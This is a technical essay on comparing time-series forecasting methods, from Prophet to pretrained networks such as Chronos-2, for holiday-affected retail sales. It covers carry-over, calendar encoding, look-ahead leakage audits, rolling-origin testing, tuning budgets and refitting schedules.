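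Suppose the shared part has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the local part 20. An estimate of the usual effect from one shop's two Decembers has a standard error of about 14.6 points. Pooling 1,000 shops reduces this to 3.6, whereas 2,000 independent Christmases would reduce it to less than 0.5. Because the shops share the same two Decembers, even a million of them could not reduce the error below 3.5. A third year of data would reduce it to 2.9.

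For the same reason, pooling cannot supply conditions that never occurred. Christmas fell on a Wednesday in 2024 and a Thursday in 2025, so two years of data contain no Friday Christmas, however many shops the chain owns. A global network may still do better than Prophet here because it can learn the effect of closing on a Friday from other Friday closures. Shops in several countries would also help, since their holidays fall on different dates.

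The formula also assumes that Christmas has the same usual effect on every shop, but December sales at a toy shop differ greatly from those at a sandwich bar near an office block. A network can forecast different effects for the two if it has static covariates or if their recent sales look different. Otherwise it forecasts an effect near the chain's average for both. This is still a better starting point than Prophet's prior, which centres every shop's effect on zero, but it would be badly wrong for the one shop in the chain that opens on Christmas Day.

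### Carry-over from a recent holiday

Most neural forecasters rely heavily on recent values, so a holiday or promotion in the recent input can distort the forecasts for the ordinary days that follow. *SPADE: Split Peak Attention DEcomposition* (Wolff, Olivares and colleagues, 2024) calls this carry-over and describes forecasts that are too high after a peak. Suppose the shop sells 750 items on a normal Friday but sold 1,500 on Black Friday, and the manager issues her forecast three days later. The extra 750 raise the average of the last seven days by about 107, so a network that takes its level from the last week would start every ordinary day in December about 107 too high. After a closure, the forecasts would be too low, as they are with exponential smoothing.

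Carry-over can still occur when a network is given the holiday dates. Wolff and colleagues, all at Amazon, observed it in two of the company's networks, MQCNN and MQT, which both received the dates of holidays and promotions. A network can use a flag on 27 November to discount that day's sales, but only if it has learned to do so from its training data.

Their remedy, SPADE, takes the peaks out before the network encodes the history. It first uses the known dates to mark each day as a peak ($m_t=1$) or not ($m_t=0$). It then overwrites every past peak with the last ordinary value before it:

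$$\tilde y_t = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{if } m_t = 0,\\ y_{t^*} & \text{if } m_t = 1,\end{cases}$$

where $t^*$ is the latest unmarked day before $t$. A convolutional encoder, which slides small filters along the series, summarises the cleaned history, and a decoder turns the summary into a baseline forecast $b_t$. Separately, an attention module looks only at past peaks to estimate how much an upcoming peak will add. The forecast is

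$$\hat y_t = b_t + m_t\,\Delta_t,$$

so the peak estimate $\Delta_t$ affects only the marked days.

In the manager's data, SPADE would replace Black Friday's 1,500 with Thursday's 600. The replacement ignores the weekday, so it is 150 below a normal Friday, but the original figure is 750 above one. On Amazon's retail data, SPADE's median forecasts after holidays and promotions had 30 percent less error than MQT's for the worst-affected series and 4.5 percent less over all series.

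SPADE depends on a complete list of events. If a viral video causes a surge in demand, no flag marks the day and the peak stays in the history. The peak module also helps little when demand has no extreme peaks, and *SPADE-S* (2025), a follow-up, calls it unnecessary for one such dataset. Zhu and colleagues' own model, Loki, uses one learned event response both to remove past effects and add future ones.

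### Pretrained models with built-in covariates

A pretrained model's weights are already fixed when the manager first uses it, so it has to estimate the effect of her Christmas flag from the history she supplies with the request. Researchers call this in-context learning. Amazon's *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) arranges the target and the covariates as parallel series that cover both the past and the horizon. Known-future covariates have values throughout. For sales and past-only covariates, the horizon is filled with zeros, and a mask marks those entries as unknown.

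Chronos-2 then rescales each series with its own past mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde v_t = \sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{v_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

The inverse hyperbolic sine behaves like a logarithm for large values, so a Black Friday five standard deviations above the mean enters the model as 2.3 instead of 5. This should limit carry-over, though it doesn't remove the peak. Chronos-2 then cuts each series into patches, which are short runs of consecutive days, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its attention layers alternate between time attention, which combines the patches of one series, and group attention, which combines different series at the same patch position. The holiday flag can affect the sales forecast through group attention. For each day, the model outputs 21 quantiles, from the level that sales should fall below 1 percent of the time to the level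 they should fall below 99 percent of the time.

Chronos-2 was trained on a lot of data, but its input doesn't identify the holiday as Christmas. The model receives the flag as an unnamed column of numbers, and positions in the series instead of dates. All of its training tasks with covariates were also synthetic, made by Ansari and colleagues, who imposed relationships between artificial series. This training can teach a model to match a pulse in one series with a drop in another, but the size of the drop in this shop has to come from the shop's own three Christmases, much as it does with Prophet.

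She can change this by putting several shops into one group. Group attention then pools information across them without retraining. Ansari and colleagues found that this helped most on a benchmark with mainly short histories. However, Chronos-2 has no input for static covariates, so the manager cannot label the shops by location or type.

An extended version of *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) includes examples from single retail series. When a shop closed for a long period, the model without covariates produced very wide prediction intervals. With a flag for open days, the intervals stayed narrow during the closure and the forecast rose again at the reopening. In another example, the model received a schedule with a promotion on every future day, which had never occurred in the history. It forecast high sales and widened its intervals considerably. This is sensible, and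 Prophet's default intervals would not reflect how unfamiliar such a schedule is. But these cases are hand-picked, so they only show that the mechanism can work.

A model's limit on input history can also exclude past holidays. Chronos-2 accepts at most 8,192 past steps, which is over 22 years of daily data but only 341 days of hourly data. When it forecasts Christmas sales from hourly data, the previous Christmas would usually fall outside that window.

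Google's TimesFM-3, announced on 31 August 2026 (Jain and Sen, *TimesFM-3*, 2026), also alternates attention along time with attention across series. According to *Foundation or Formula* (2026), it uses patches of 32 steps and forecasts the whole horizon in one pass. The Forecasting Company's t0 models also use 32-step patches (Meyer and colleagues). With daily data, one such patch covers the manager's whole horizon. Attention across series therefore doesn't match 25 December in one series directly with 25 December in another, and the list of numbers representing the patch has to preserve the holiday's position. This may make one-day closures harder to forecast than long promotions.

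*CITRAS-FM* (2026) describes another difficulty for networks that predict each patch from the one before it. If attention across series stays within the current patch, the network uses the current promotions rather than those in the next patch, which is the one it is predicting. *CITRAS-FM* therefore shifts this attention one patch ahead for covariates whose future values are known. In t0, attention over time runs in both directions for these covariates, so information about a future holiday can reach earlier positions.

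That solution creates a risk during training, when the window also contains the sales that the model has to predict. If the covariates could absorb information from those sales, the two-way time attention could carry it back to an earlier date, where the sales series could use it to predict the same sales. Meyer and colleagues prevent this by letting the sales series draw on known-future covariates but not the reverse. Their synthetic training data also include closures, spikes, delayed effects and decoy covariates that have no effect, so that the model can learn to ignore useless columns. Like Chronos-2, t0 doesn't accept static covariates.

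### How the calendar is written down

A model with fixed weights leaves the analyst few choices, but one of them is how to turn the calendar into numbers. One-hot encoding gives each category, such as each weekday, its own column of zeros and ones. Ordinal encoding numbers the categories. Target encoding replaces each category with the average of the past values in it:

$$T_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t:\,x_t=c} y_t,$$

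where $n_c$ is the number of past steps in category $c$. If the shop sells 400 items on an average Sunday, every Sunday in the covariate has the value 400. The column is then already a rough forecast on the scale of the target.

Chronos-2 uses target encoding for categories when it forecasts one target, but ordinal encoding when it forecasts several together. Ravazzolo (2026), in *Discussion of the paper “From Univariate to Universal Forecasting”*, criticises this use of ordinal encoding because it may be less effective for complex relationships. If no holiday is coded as 0, Easter as 1 and Christmas as 2, then Easter is halfway between an ordinary day and Christmas, which has no basis in the data.

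*On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues, 2026) tests seven encodings of the same hours, weekdays and holidays in four pretrained models, using nine hourly datasets from energy, transport, traffic and water. For Chronos-2, one-hot columns with a holiday flag reduced the average error on holidays by 9 percent compared with no covariates, while the best target encoding reduced it by 45 percent. If a pretrained model performs poorly with holiday covariates, the encoding may therefore be the reason.

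One of the study's target encodings treats every public holiday as a Sunday. This is crude, but it pools examples within a single series, drawing on dozens of Sundays instead of a handful of holidays. Another encoding averages holidays separately for each weekday, which is more precise but leaves very few past values in each average. The Sunday encoding had the lower error on holidays in all four models. Electricity demand on a holiday may well resemble demand on a Sunday, but the encoding would be a poor choice for a shop that opens on Sundays and closes at Christmas.

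### Forecasting from a table, or from a regression's remainder

TabPFN-TS treats forecasting as filling in a table, as boosted trees do. In *From Tables to Time*, Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025) give each day a row. The columns hold a running day number, sine and cosine terms for calendar cycles, other cycles an algorithm detects in the series, and any known-future covariates. Past rows include the sales figure, and the model predicts it for the future rows. Its network, TabPFN-v2, was trained on millions of synthetic tables and no time series. It takes the shop's whole table as input and predicts all 28 days at once, without adjusting its weights.

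The model has no lag columns, so the sales of 27 November are not a direct input to the forecast for 1 December. They are one row in the table, and the holiday flag separates that row from ordinary days, which should make carry-over less of a problem. Without lag columns, however, the model cannot use past-only covariates such as visitor counts, and it can detect a recent rise in sales only through the day number and the calendar.

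Hoo and colleagues also found in their tests that TabPFN-TS doesn't continue a trend beyond the range of past values. Like tree-based models, it only interpolates between known cases. If the shop has been growing and 23 December 2026 is due to be its busiest day ever, the forecast will probably be too low. The 2025 version also took roughly 30 times as much computing time as two other pretrained models, because it processes each series separately.

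Some pretrained models have no input for covariates at all. Ansari and colleagues list TimesFM-2.5, the predecessor of TimesFM-3, among them. Users can still add holidays through a separate linear regression, and Google's code allows two orders. In one, the regression comes first:

$$y_t = \beta^\top x_t + r_t, \qquad \hat y_{T+j} = \beta^\top x_{T+j} + \hat r_{T+j}.$$

The regression estimates $\beta$ from the past, TimesFM forecasts the remainder $r_t$, and the software adds the effects of the future covariates to that forecast. This method closely resembles a regression with ARIMA errors, with a pretrained network in place of the ARIMA model. It also reduces carry-over, because the regression subtracts the estimated holiday effect before the network receives the history.

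But fitting the two parts separately can cause errors. Suppose the shop has doubled its sales in three years and ran promotions only in the third. A regression on the promotion flag alone attributes much of the growth to the promotions. Subtracting this inflated effect leaves false dips in the recent history, which the network may repeat. In the other order, TimesFM forecasts the raw series and the regression models its errors. That avoids the false dips, but the holiday stays in the network's input, so carry-over can return. In either order, the covariate effects are linear, and each shop's regression learns only from that shop's Christmases. *Forecasting with Chronos-2*, a guide from the machine-learning library AutoGluon, likewise lists support for known-future covariates as an add-on for the older Chronos models and as built in only for Chronos-2.

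### Models that cannot use future holidays

Several well-known networks use only past values of the series. Zhu and colleagues put DLinear, PatchTST and iTransformer in this group, and Meyer and colleagues note that N-BEATS in its original form also handles only a single series. Other models, such as TimeXer, accept only past covariates, so they can use last month's visitor counts but not the fact that 25 December is a holiday.

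DLinear, the clearest example, splits the recent history into a moving average and a remainder, applies a linear formula to each, and adds the results. Every forecast is therefore a weighted sum of past values, and the weights depend on how many days ahead the forecast is, not on the date. PatchTST replaces the linear formula with attention over patches, but its only input is still the series' past values. If the shop's recent sales were identical on 30 November and 28 February, either model would give the same 28-day forecast on both dates, although only the first forecast covers Christmas.

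A long enough input window can help with fixed-date holidays, because a network may learn to repeat a drop from 365 days earlier. This doesn't work for Easter, or for a promotion that a manager scheduled last week. These limits apply to the standard versions, and an analyst could combine any of these models with a separate holiday regression, as TimesFM-2.5 users do. A study that compares standard PatchTST with Prophet plus a holiday calendar gives only Prophet the date of the next holiday.

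## Which covariate values a model may see at forecast time

To give competing models equal information, a tester first has to work out which values were available at the forecast origin. A model may use only those values, whichever dates they describe. For example, a shop manager forecasting on 30 November may use the 20 December entry in a promotion plan that head office sent out in October. She may not use a correction to the 28 November sales that the accounts office makes on 3 December.

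A test on past data can easily give a model information it could not have had at the forecast origin, because the finished table already contains the later values. This error, called leakage, cannot occur in live forecasting, where those values do not exist yet. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a test with leakage confuses a model's ability with the information it received. Leakage also distorts comparisons with Prophet, since models differ in which columns they can use.

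### An audit of the shop's table

Suppose a consultant tests several models in January 2027. The forecast origin is closing time on 30 November 2026. The consultant's table has one row for each of the next 28 days, and eight of its columns need checking.

| Column | Available on 30 November? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday | Yes | None |
| Public holiday | Yes, unless the government announced it later | Use the calendar as it stood on 30 November |
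| Planned promotion | Yes, if head office had fixed the plan | Keep a dated copy of the plan |
| Promotion changed on 10 December | No | Use the original plan, although it proved wrong |
| Price | Only for prices already set | Use the price list of 30 November, without later markdowns |
| Temperature | No | Use a forecast published by 30 November, then seasonal averages |
| Same-day customer count | No | Drop it; counts up to 30 November may stay |
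| Sales one day earlier | Only for 1 December | Use lags of at least 28 days, or the model's own forecasts |

Even a holiday column can include information that was unavailable at forecast time. On 10 September 2022, the United Kingdom announced a bank holiday for Queen Elizabeth II's funeral on 19 September. Holiday packages now list that date, so a model's inputs in a test with a forecast origin of 31 August 2022 could include a closure that nobody expected at the time.

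The changed promotion is harder to spot. Suppose head office planned it for 14 to 20 December, then on 10 December extended it to Christmas Eve because sales were poor. If the database keeps only the final dates, they include later information about the four extra days and, indirectly, about the weak sales that prompted them. If no copy of the original plan survives, it is safest to leave the promotion column out. Late markdowns cause the same problem in the price column. A price calculated as takings divided by items sold is worse, because it comes from the sales the model has to forecast.

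The one-day lag is an easy mistake because creating it takes a single step: copy the sales column and shift it down by one row. For 1 December the new column holds the sales of 30 November, which the manager has after closing time. For 2 December it holds the sales of 1 December, which she doesn't have. A lag of $k$ days is available for day $h$ of the horizon only if

$$k \ge h,$$

so a seven-day lag works only up to 7 December. If the consultant fills in the actual sales anyway, the test becomes 28 separate one-day forecasts. This flatters boosted trees and any network that takes the column, but Prophet gains nothing unless the consultant adds the lag as a regressor.

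Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026) carried out an audit of this kind in *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*. Once a day, they forecast a Dutch university building's hourly electricity use for the next 24 hours. They removed the number of people in the building, the cumulative room bookings and the electricity use one hour earlier because their values would not be available for the whole forecast. They kept the use 24 and 168 hours earlier, which is available for every hour of the forecast. The records did not show when the university had published its opening hours and examination weeks, so the researchers had to assume that both were available a day ahead.

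The rule also applies to training rows. The row for 20 December 2025 should contain only what was available on 30 November 2025. If it contains the final promotion dates and the actual temperature, the model learns to rely too heavily on these columns, and its forecasts can get worse in live use, when it receives plans and predictions instead. Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, describes this mismatch in electricity forecasting, where it can make a model perform worse for no visible reason.

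### The customer counts in the Rossmann data

The drugstore chain Rossmann supplied daily sales from 1,115 shops for a 2015 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. Contestants had 31 months of history and had to forecast up to 48 days ahead (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020, *Kaggle forecasting competitions*). The data also include the number of customers for each day.

Sales are the number of customers multiplied by the average amount each one spends. If the number of customers typically varies by 30 percent from day to day and the average spend by 5 percent, a model that receives the customer count only has to predict the average spend. The count also falls to zero whenever a shop is closed, so it shows the model every closure. A comparison that includes the customer count as an input mostly tests how well each model converts customers into sales.

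Researchers who forecast these sales have often removed the customer count. *Explainable boosted linear regression for time series forecasting* (2020) drops it because it is related to sales and would itself have to be forecast. *Universal Embeddings of Tabular Data* (2025) excludes it because it is not usually available beforehand, and Zhu and colleagues also withheld same-day counts from the models in their 28-day test. By contrast, *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (2022) includes an exercise in predicting one day's sales from inputs that include that day's 712 customers. In one of the two model explanations shown, the customer count has an importance weight of 1.18, while the weights for the shop, the weekday and the shop type are all at most 0.02 in magnitude. Including the same-day count does no harm in an exercise about explanations, but it would make the scores in a forecasting test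 meaningless.

A model can't use the customer count for the day being forecast, but it can use earlier counts as a past-only covariate. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, lists five known-future covariates and one past-only covariate, presumably the customer count, for the daily Rossmann task.

### Observed weather, reanalysis and archived forecasts

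Observed weather comes from instruments. Vasulkar and colleagues, for example, used a station at Rotterdam Airport, about 4 km from their building. A reanalysis, such as the widely used ERA5, reconstructs past weather on a regular grid by combining observations with a weather model. It is convenient where there is no station nearby, but, like station records, it contains information that was not available at forecast time. An archived forecast is a saved copy of a prediction that a weather service issued at the time.

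Of these, only an archived forecast can show what the manager could have known on 30 November about the weather on 10 December. Even an archived forecast is unlikely to help for 24 December, because the longest weather-model runs that Alfalah lists extend 15 or 16 days. For the second half of her horizon, the manager would have to use the usual temperature for the time of year.

Archived weather forecasts can also leak information that was unavailable at forecast time. Alfalah distinguishes between when a weather model's run starts (the issue time), when users can first obtain the forecast, and when its values stop changing. Archives label forecasts by issue time, so the obvious query, for the latest forecast issued before a deadline, can return one that was not yet available. Alfalah checked this for forecasts of wind power, solar power and electricity demand in Great Britain, where one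 day-ahead electricity auction closes at 09:50 local time. Forecasts from the 06:00 UTC run of GFS, an American weather model, typically appear about 3.6 hours later, at roughly 09:36 UTC. That is just before the auction closes in winter, but in summer it closes at 08:50 UTC. The query returned an unpublished forecast on 99.8 percent of days in summer, compared with 0.6 percent in winter.

The apparent gain in accuracy from these wrongly chosen forecasts ranged from −9 to +24 percent, depending on the variable, weather model, auction and season. A tester therefore can't assume that such a leak is harmless, or correct for it with a fixed adjustment. The leak probably matters little for a shop forecasting four weeks ahead, but it could change the result of a comparison of day-ahead electricity forecasts. Vasulkar and colleagues had no publication times for their archived forecasts, so they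 could not reconstruct exactly what an operator would have seen. But changing the weather source altered their chosen model's average error by less than 1 percent.

The surest protection is to run the test live. *EnergyBench* (2026) freezes the inputs when the European day-ahead electricity market closes and collects every model's forecast before the outcome is known. It gives the same weather forecasts to models from seven pretrained families, so it can measure how much each model gains from them. But Shchur and colleagues argue that live tests are poorly suited to model development because the actual values may take months to arrive.

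### What a test with observed future weather measures

Many tests give the model the weather that actually occurred. Zhu and colleagues did so for taxi traffic in Beijing and bike rentals in Seoul, and *fev-bench* labels weather as a known-future covariate in its European electricity load tasks. Such a test measures how much a model's error would fall if weather forecasts were never wrong. This is legitimate to measure, but it does not show how accurate the model would be in use.

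It also favours the models that respond most strongly to weather. Take a model whose sales forecast rises by $\beta$ for each extra degree, and let $s$ be its root mean squared error when it receives the true temperature. If the temperature forecast has an independent error with standard deviation $\tau$, the model's error in use is

$$\sqrt{s^2+\beta^2\tau^2}.$$

With $\beta = 20$ and $s = 60$, this model beats a rival that ignores the weather and has an error of 75. But if temperature forecasts are typically off by 3 degrees, the model's error rises to about 85, while the rival's stays at 75.

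Errors in the future covariates can change which model is most accurate. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) compares day-ahead forecasts of electricity load on three real datasets. The models received the true future covariates, mainly weather, and then the same covariates with random noise added. With the true values, a fine-tuned Chronos-2 had the lowest error on all three datasets. At noise level 1, the noise was as large as the typical error of an ARIMA model forecasting the same covariates, and TimesNet, a convolutional network trained from scratch, had the lowest error on all three. In New England, Chronos-2's mean absolute error rose from 229.8 to 337.3, and TimesNet's from 264.0 to 300.6.

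The California results show that perfect foresight can be misleading even for a single model. The fine-tuned Chronos-2 had an error of 567 without future covariates and 479 with their true values. At noise level 1, the error was 590, worse than with no future covariates.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger. Kaljevic and colleagues added the noise only when the models made forecasts, so no model could learn during training that the covariates were unreliable. The noise was also independent from hour to hour, whereas a real weather forecast tends to be too warm or too cold for hours at a time. It is unclear which noise level matches the errors of a real weather service, and at half of level 1 Chronos-2 still led on all three datasets. The experiments do show that the ranking of models can depend on the accuracy of the future covariates, so a test with perfect covariates is not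 enough to choose a model.

Observed weather is more useful for ruling a column out, because a model that gains nothing from the actual values is unlikely to gain from a forecast of them. In their review of six Kaggle competitions, Bojer and Meldgaard found that weather and economic variables brought little benefit even though contestants had the actual values, while promotions, holidays and other events helped a great deal in most of the competitions that supplied them. In one competition the task was to predict Walmart's sales around extreme weather, and even there the winner reported that the weather data had not helped much.

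### Three comparisons worth reporting

Once the audit is done, the tester can run all the models without covariates to see which forecasts best from a series' own past. Prophet's seasonal cycles depend on dates, which DLinear never receives, so the tester must decide whether dates count as covariates. A sensible convention is to let each model keep its ordinary seasonal cycles and to remove the holiday table and every other covariate. The results then give little evidence of how well the models forecast Christmas week.

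Giving all the models the same covariates instead shows which model makes the best use of the same information. The shared list can include only covariates that every model accepts, so past customer counts would have to be left out if Prophet is included. Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues (2023) note in *TSPP* that some models cannot take covariates at all, so this comparison has to exclude them. Kaljevic and colleagues were left with three of their eight models once they supplied future covariates.

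Zhu and colleagues' results on the Rossmann data show why the two comparisons should not be mixed. Prophet received the future promotions, holidays and opening days, and had a standardised error of 0.192, compared with 0.248 for PatchTST, the best neural network without future covariates. TiDE, the Temporal Fusion Transformer and DAG, all neural networks that received the same future events as Prophet, had errors between 0.155 and 0.160. The inputs were still not identical, because the models encoded the calendar differently. For instance, NeuralProphet received the position within the year as well as the weekday, while Prophet received only the weekday.

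To find out which tool would serve the manager best, the tester gives each model the best inputs it can use that also pass the audit, and chooses them using data from before the test period. Prophet might get a full holiday table with windows around Christmas, and Chronos-2 might get the past customer counts as well. If Chronos-2 wins, the counts may be the reason, and the tester can check by running it again without them.

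## Giving each model comparable history, tuning and refitting

After choosing the columns, the consultant has to decide which dates to forecast from, how much history to give each model, and how much effort to spend on tuning and refitting it. A single forecast from 30 November 2026 is not enough, because it covers only one December and a poor model can do well once by chance.

### Testing from many origins

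Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the forecast from a series of past dates, each time using only earlier data. Suppose the shop's records now run from 1 December 2023 to 28 December 2026. The test goes as follows:

1. Take the records up to closing time on Monday 1 December 2025 and hide everything later.
2. Fit or update each model on those records and forecast the next 28 days.
3. Compare the forecasts with the actual sales, and store each error with the number of days ahead.
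4. Move the origin forward by a fixed step and repeat, up to a last origin on 30 November 2026.
5. Average the errors over all the origins.

The history can start on a fixed date and grow (an expanding window), or stay the same length as new days replace the oldest ones (a sliding window).

A step of one day produces the most forecasts, but successive ones are nearly identical. They cover 27 of the same 28 days, and one more day of sales hardly changes the fitted model. Suppose the forecast for a given day doesn't change at all between origins, and errors on different days are independent and equally variable. With a horizon of $H$ days and a step of $s$ days, no longer than $H$, the average errors of two successive forecasts then have a correlation of

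$$\rho = 1 - \frac{s}{H}.$$

This is 0.96 for daily origins and 0.5 for origins 14 days apart. Real errors are usually more correlated than this, because a model that misses a change in trend is wrong in the same direction for weeks.

Taylor and Letham recommend making one forecast every half horizon, which here means every 14 days. Most days then have two forecasts, one issued up to 14 days before and one 15 to 28 days before. Spacing the forecasts out saves computing time. Taylor and Letham also point out that correlated errors don't bias the average but contain less information than the same number of independent errors.

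| Days between origins | Forecasts | Days shared by successive forecasts | Forecasts that include a Christmas Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 27 | 28 |
| 14 | 27 | 14 | 3 |
| 28 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

All three schedules test the models on the same two Christmases. If snow kept customers away before one of them, testing from more forecast origins only measures the effect of that same snow again. The test period therefore has to include the holidays that matter, preferably more than once.

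Large benchmarks often have few forecast origins. In *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 test windows for datasets with fewer than ten series, up to 10 for those with as many as 2,000, and one for larger datasets. The daily M5 task has 30,490 series of Walmart sales but only one 28-day test window, which cannot contain both Christmas and Easter. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that studies of pretrained models typically use many series but split each one at only one date.

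### History long enough to contain the holiday

A model needs past occurrences of a holiday to estimate its effect, and a year of data may not contain one. Easter fell on 31 March 2024 and on 20 April 2025, 385 days apart. A 52-week sliding window that ends on 19 April 2025 starts on 21 April 2024, three weeks after the earlier Easter. Prophet's Easter column is then zero throughout the history, and the prior leaves the coefficient at zero, so Prophet forecasts Easter Sunday as an ordinary Sunday.

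An earlier forecast with the same window length does have an Easter to learn from. If the last occurrence was $g$ days before the coming one, and the coming one is $h$ days ahead, a window of $L$ days contains the last occurrence only if

$$L + h > g.$$

With $L = 364$ and $g = 385$, this holds for origins up to 29 March 2025. From 30 March the window no longer contains an Easter, so the forecast for Easter may get worse as the day approaches. The problem does not occur in 2026, because Easter falls only 350 days after Easter 2025. An expanding window avoids the problem once it contains one Easter, though a single example still gives a noisy estimate.

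"The same history" can mean different things for different models. A trained network learns its weights from the whole training period, which may contain several Easters, but its input for a forecast may be only the last few weeks. Prophet fitted to only those weeks would have no Easter to learn from. A zero-shot pretrained model is closer to Prophet here, because any evidence of how a particular shop trades at Easter has to be in its input. The fairest rule is probably to give every model access to the same records from the same starting date, let each use as much as it can, and report how much each used.

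Limits on input history can be severe with hourly data. Shchur and colleagues cut the history of their statistical models to 1,000 steps to avoid long run times. Two of their pretrained models, TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, used at most 2,048 steps, and TimesFM-2.5 used up to 16,000. With daily data, all three limits cover more than two and a half years. With hourly data, they cover about 42, 85 and 667 days, so only TimesFM-2.5 could have the previous Christmas in its input when forecasting the next one.

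Giving every network the same input length can also favor some models over others. When Baczek and colleagues lengthened the input from one hour to one day on five-minute traffic data, the mean absolute error of N-BEATS fell from 1.97 to 1.74, but that of DeepAR rose from 1.73 to 1.90. It therefore makes more sense to tune the input length for each model. Longer inputs also slow down training, so a tester can try fewer configurations in the same time.

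### Tuning budgets and random seeds

Suppose the consultant tries fifty configurations of a network and reports the one with the lowest error on the test period. Even if all fifty are equally good, their test errors will differ by chance. If these differences are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 2 percent, the reported one will on average look about 4.5 percent better than it is. Choosing datasets after seeing the results has a similar effect. Meyer and colleagues cite a study by Roque and colleagues in which picking just four favourable datasets could make 46 percent of the models look like the best available.

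The remedy is to choose the settings on a separate validation period before the test. For the shop, forecast origins could run from December 2024 to early November 2025. The validation period should contain a Christmas and an Easter too, because Prophet's holiday prior makes almost no difference on ordinary days. Setting this period aside uses up scarce data, and the models would have only one earlier Christmas to learn from for the first validation forecast. The consultant would also have to switch on Prophet's yearly cycle by hand, because the history is shorter than two years.

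How to divide tuning effort fairly is less clear. Giving every model the same number of trials favours those that are slow to train, while giving them equal computing time favours quick ones. Baczek and colleagues gave every model 1,344 GPU hours per dataset, which is a week on a machine with eight GPUs. A budget that large is of little use for Prophet, which fits quickly and has few settings worth tuning. Human effort is even harder to equalise. In the same study, someone with Kaggle's highest rank, Grandmaster, configured the boosted trees by hand.

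A practical compromise is to tune each model until further trials stop reducing its validation error, and to report the number of trials and hours used. Comparing all models at their default settings is also fair, and more relevant to users who will never tune a model. Comparing a tuned network with default Prophet is hard to justify unless the study also reports results for a tuned Prophet.

Networks also start from random weights, so training the same configuration twice gives different errors. Baczek and colleagues trained the best configuration of each model 64 or 256 times, depending on the dataset. On hourly electricity use, the Temporal Fusion Transformer averaged a mean absolute error of 41.72, with a standard deviation of 0.71 between runs. N-HITS, a relative of N-BEATS, averaged 42.30, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If these errors are roughly normal, training each network once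 would give N-HITS the lower error about one time in five.

Averaging forecasts from many runs can also change the ranking. Single runs of the Temporal Fusion Transformer had a higher average error than the boosted trees, whose error was 40.67. When Baczek and colleagues averaged the forecasts of 256 runs of each model, the network's error was 40.40 and the trees' was 40.44. Prophet gains nothing from averaging, because its default fit is practically the same every time. Studies should therefore report the spread between seeds and whether the network's score comes from one run or an average of many.

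### Daily refits and frozen weights

Between forecast origins, a tester can refit a model on the newly available days or keep it frozen. Meyer and colleagues note that with a fixed training set, the only remaining work is computing the forecasts. But freezing affects some models more than others. A frozen network still receives last week's sales as input and can follow a change in level. A Prophet model frozen on 1 December 2025 would forecast November 2026 from a curve fitted without data from the eleven months in between.

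The opposite arrangement is unfair to the network. If the consultant refits Prophet every fortnight but trains the network only once, at the start of the test, only Prophet will have been fitted to data from Christmas 2025 when both models forecast Christmas 2026.

Refitting every model at every origin removes the imbalance but takes a lot of computing time. Shchur and colleagues did this for the deep networks they trained on each task. The Temporal Fusion Transformer took a median of 829 seconds per 100 series, compared with 3.5 seconds for automatic exponential smoothing. A shop would more likely refit Prophet for each forecast and retrain a network every few months. A test on that schedule shows the accuracy the manager would get. A second run with equal refits would show how much accuracy the network loses by being retrained less often.

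### Design choices that studies leave unreported

Two networks with the same history and tuning can still differ in ways that a table of scores doesn't show. In the position paper *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, first posted in December 2025, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often credit a new kind of layer with gains that come from something else. They tested networks on hourly electricity and traffic data and ten-minute weather and solar power data, forecasting 96 steps ahead. They trained each network with three seeds and measured mean squared error on rescaled data.

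In one experiment they ran the same five models with and without calendar covariates. On traffic, the covariates reduced PatchTST's error from 0.383 to 0.355 and that of a plain Transformer, a network built from attention layers, from 0.479 to 0.417. DLinear's error fell from 0.285 to 0.246 on solar power but rose slightly on weather. The error of Crossformer, another attention network, hardly changed on any dataset. The published version of iTransformer uses covariates, but those of PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer do not, so a researcher who copies scores from the original papers is comparing models with different inputs.

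These gains may not carry over to the shop. The models' input covered only 96 steps, or four days of hourly data, so the calendar covariates supplied information about the weekly cycle that a longer input would have contained. The covariates encoded the time and date as smooth waves and included no holiday flags.

A second experiment compared global networks with hybrid ones, which share most of their weights across series but also have some parameters for each series. The hybrid version of the Transformer did better on electricity, with an error of 0.136 against 0.151, and on weather, with 0.153 against 0.177. On traffic, the global versions did better:

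| Error on traffic | Global | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.392 | 0.417 |
| iTransformer | 0.409 | 0.435 |

The Transformer is ahead in both columns. But a study that compared the hybrid Transformer with the global iTransformer would put iTransformer ahead, 0.409 to 0.417, and might well attribute the difference to its architecture.

For linear models, Moretti and colleagues also tested fully local versions. On weather data, DLinear had an error of 0.161 as a local model, 0.196 as a global one and 0.198 as a hybrid. These data consist of 21 different meteorological variables, so one set of coefficients suits them badly. The local version had a smaller advantage on electricity (0.184 against 0.195), and the choice made almost no difference on traffic and solar power.

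With a longer input and tuned rivals, a local linear model had the lowest squared error of ten models on the weather data, though PatchTST had the lowest absolute error. Moretti and colleagues did not test Prophet, but their results suggest that fitting each series separately is no handicap when the series have little in common. Two hundred shops of one chain probably have a lot in common, so this finding may not apply to them.

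Moretti and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that better datasets and consistent tuning would solve the problem. They agree that both are necessary, but argue that a well-tuned comparison can still lead researchers to credit the wrong component. The second is that contests between complete models have driven progress in fields such as image recognition without anyone isolating the components. They reply that such results are brittle and explain little.

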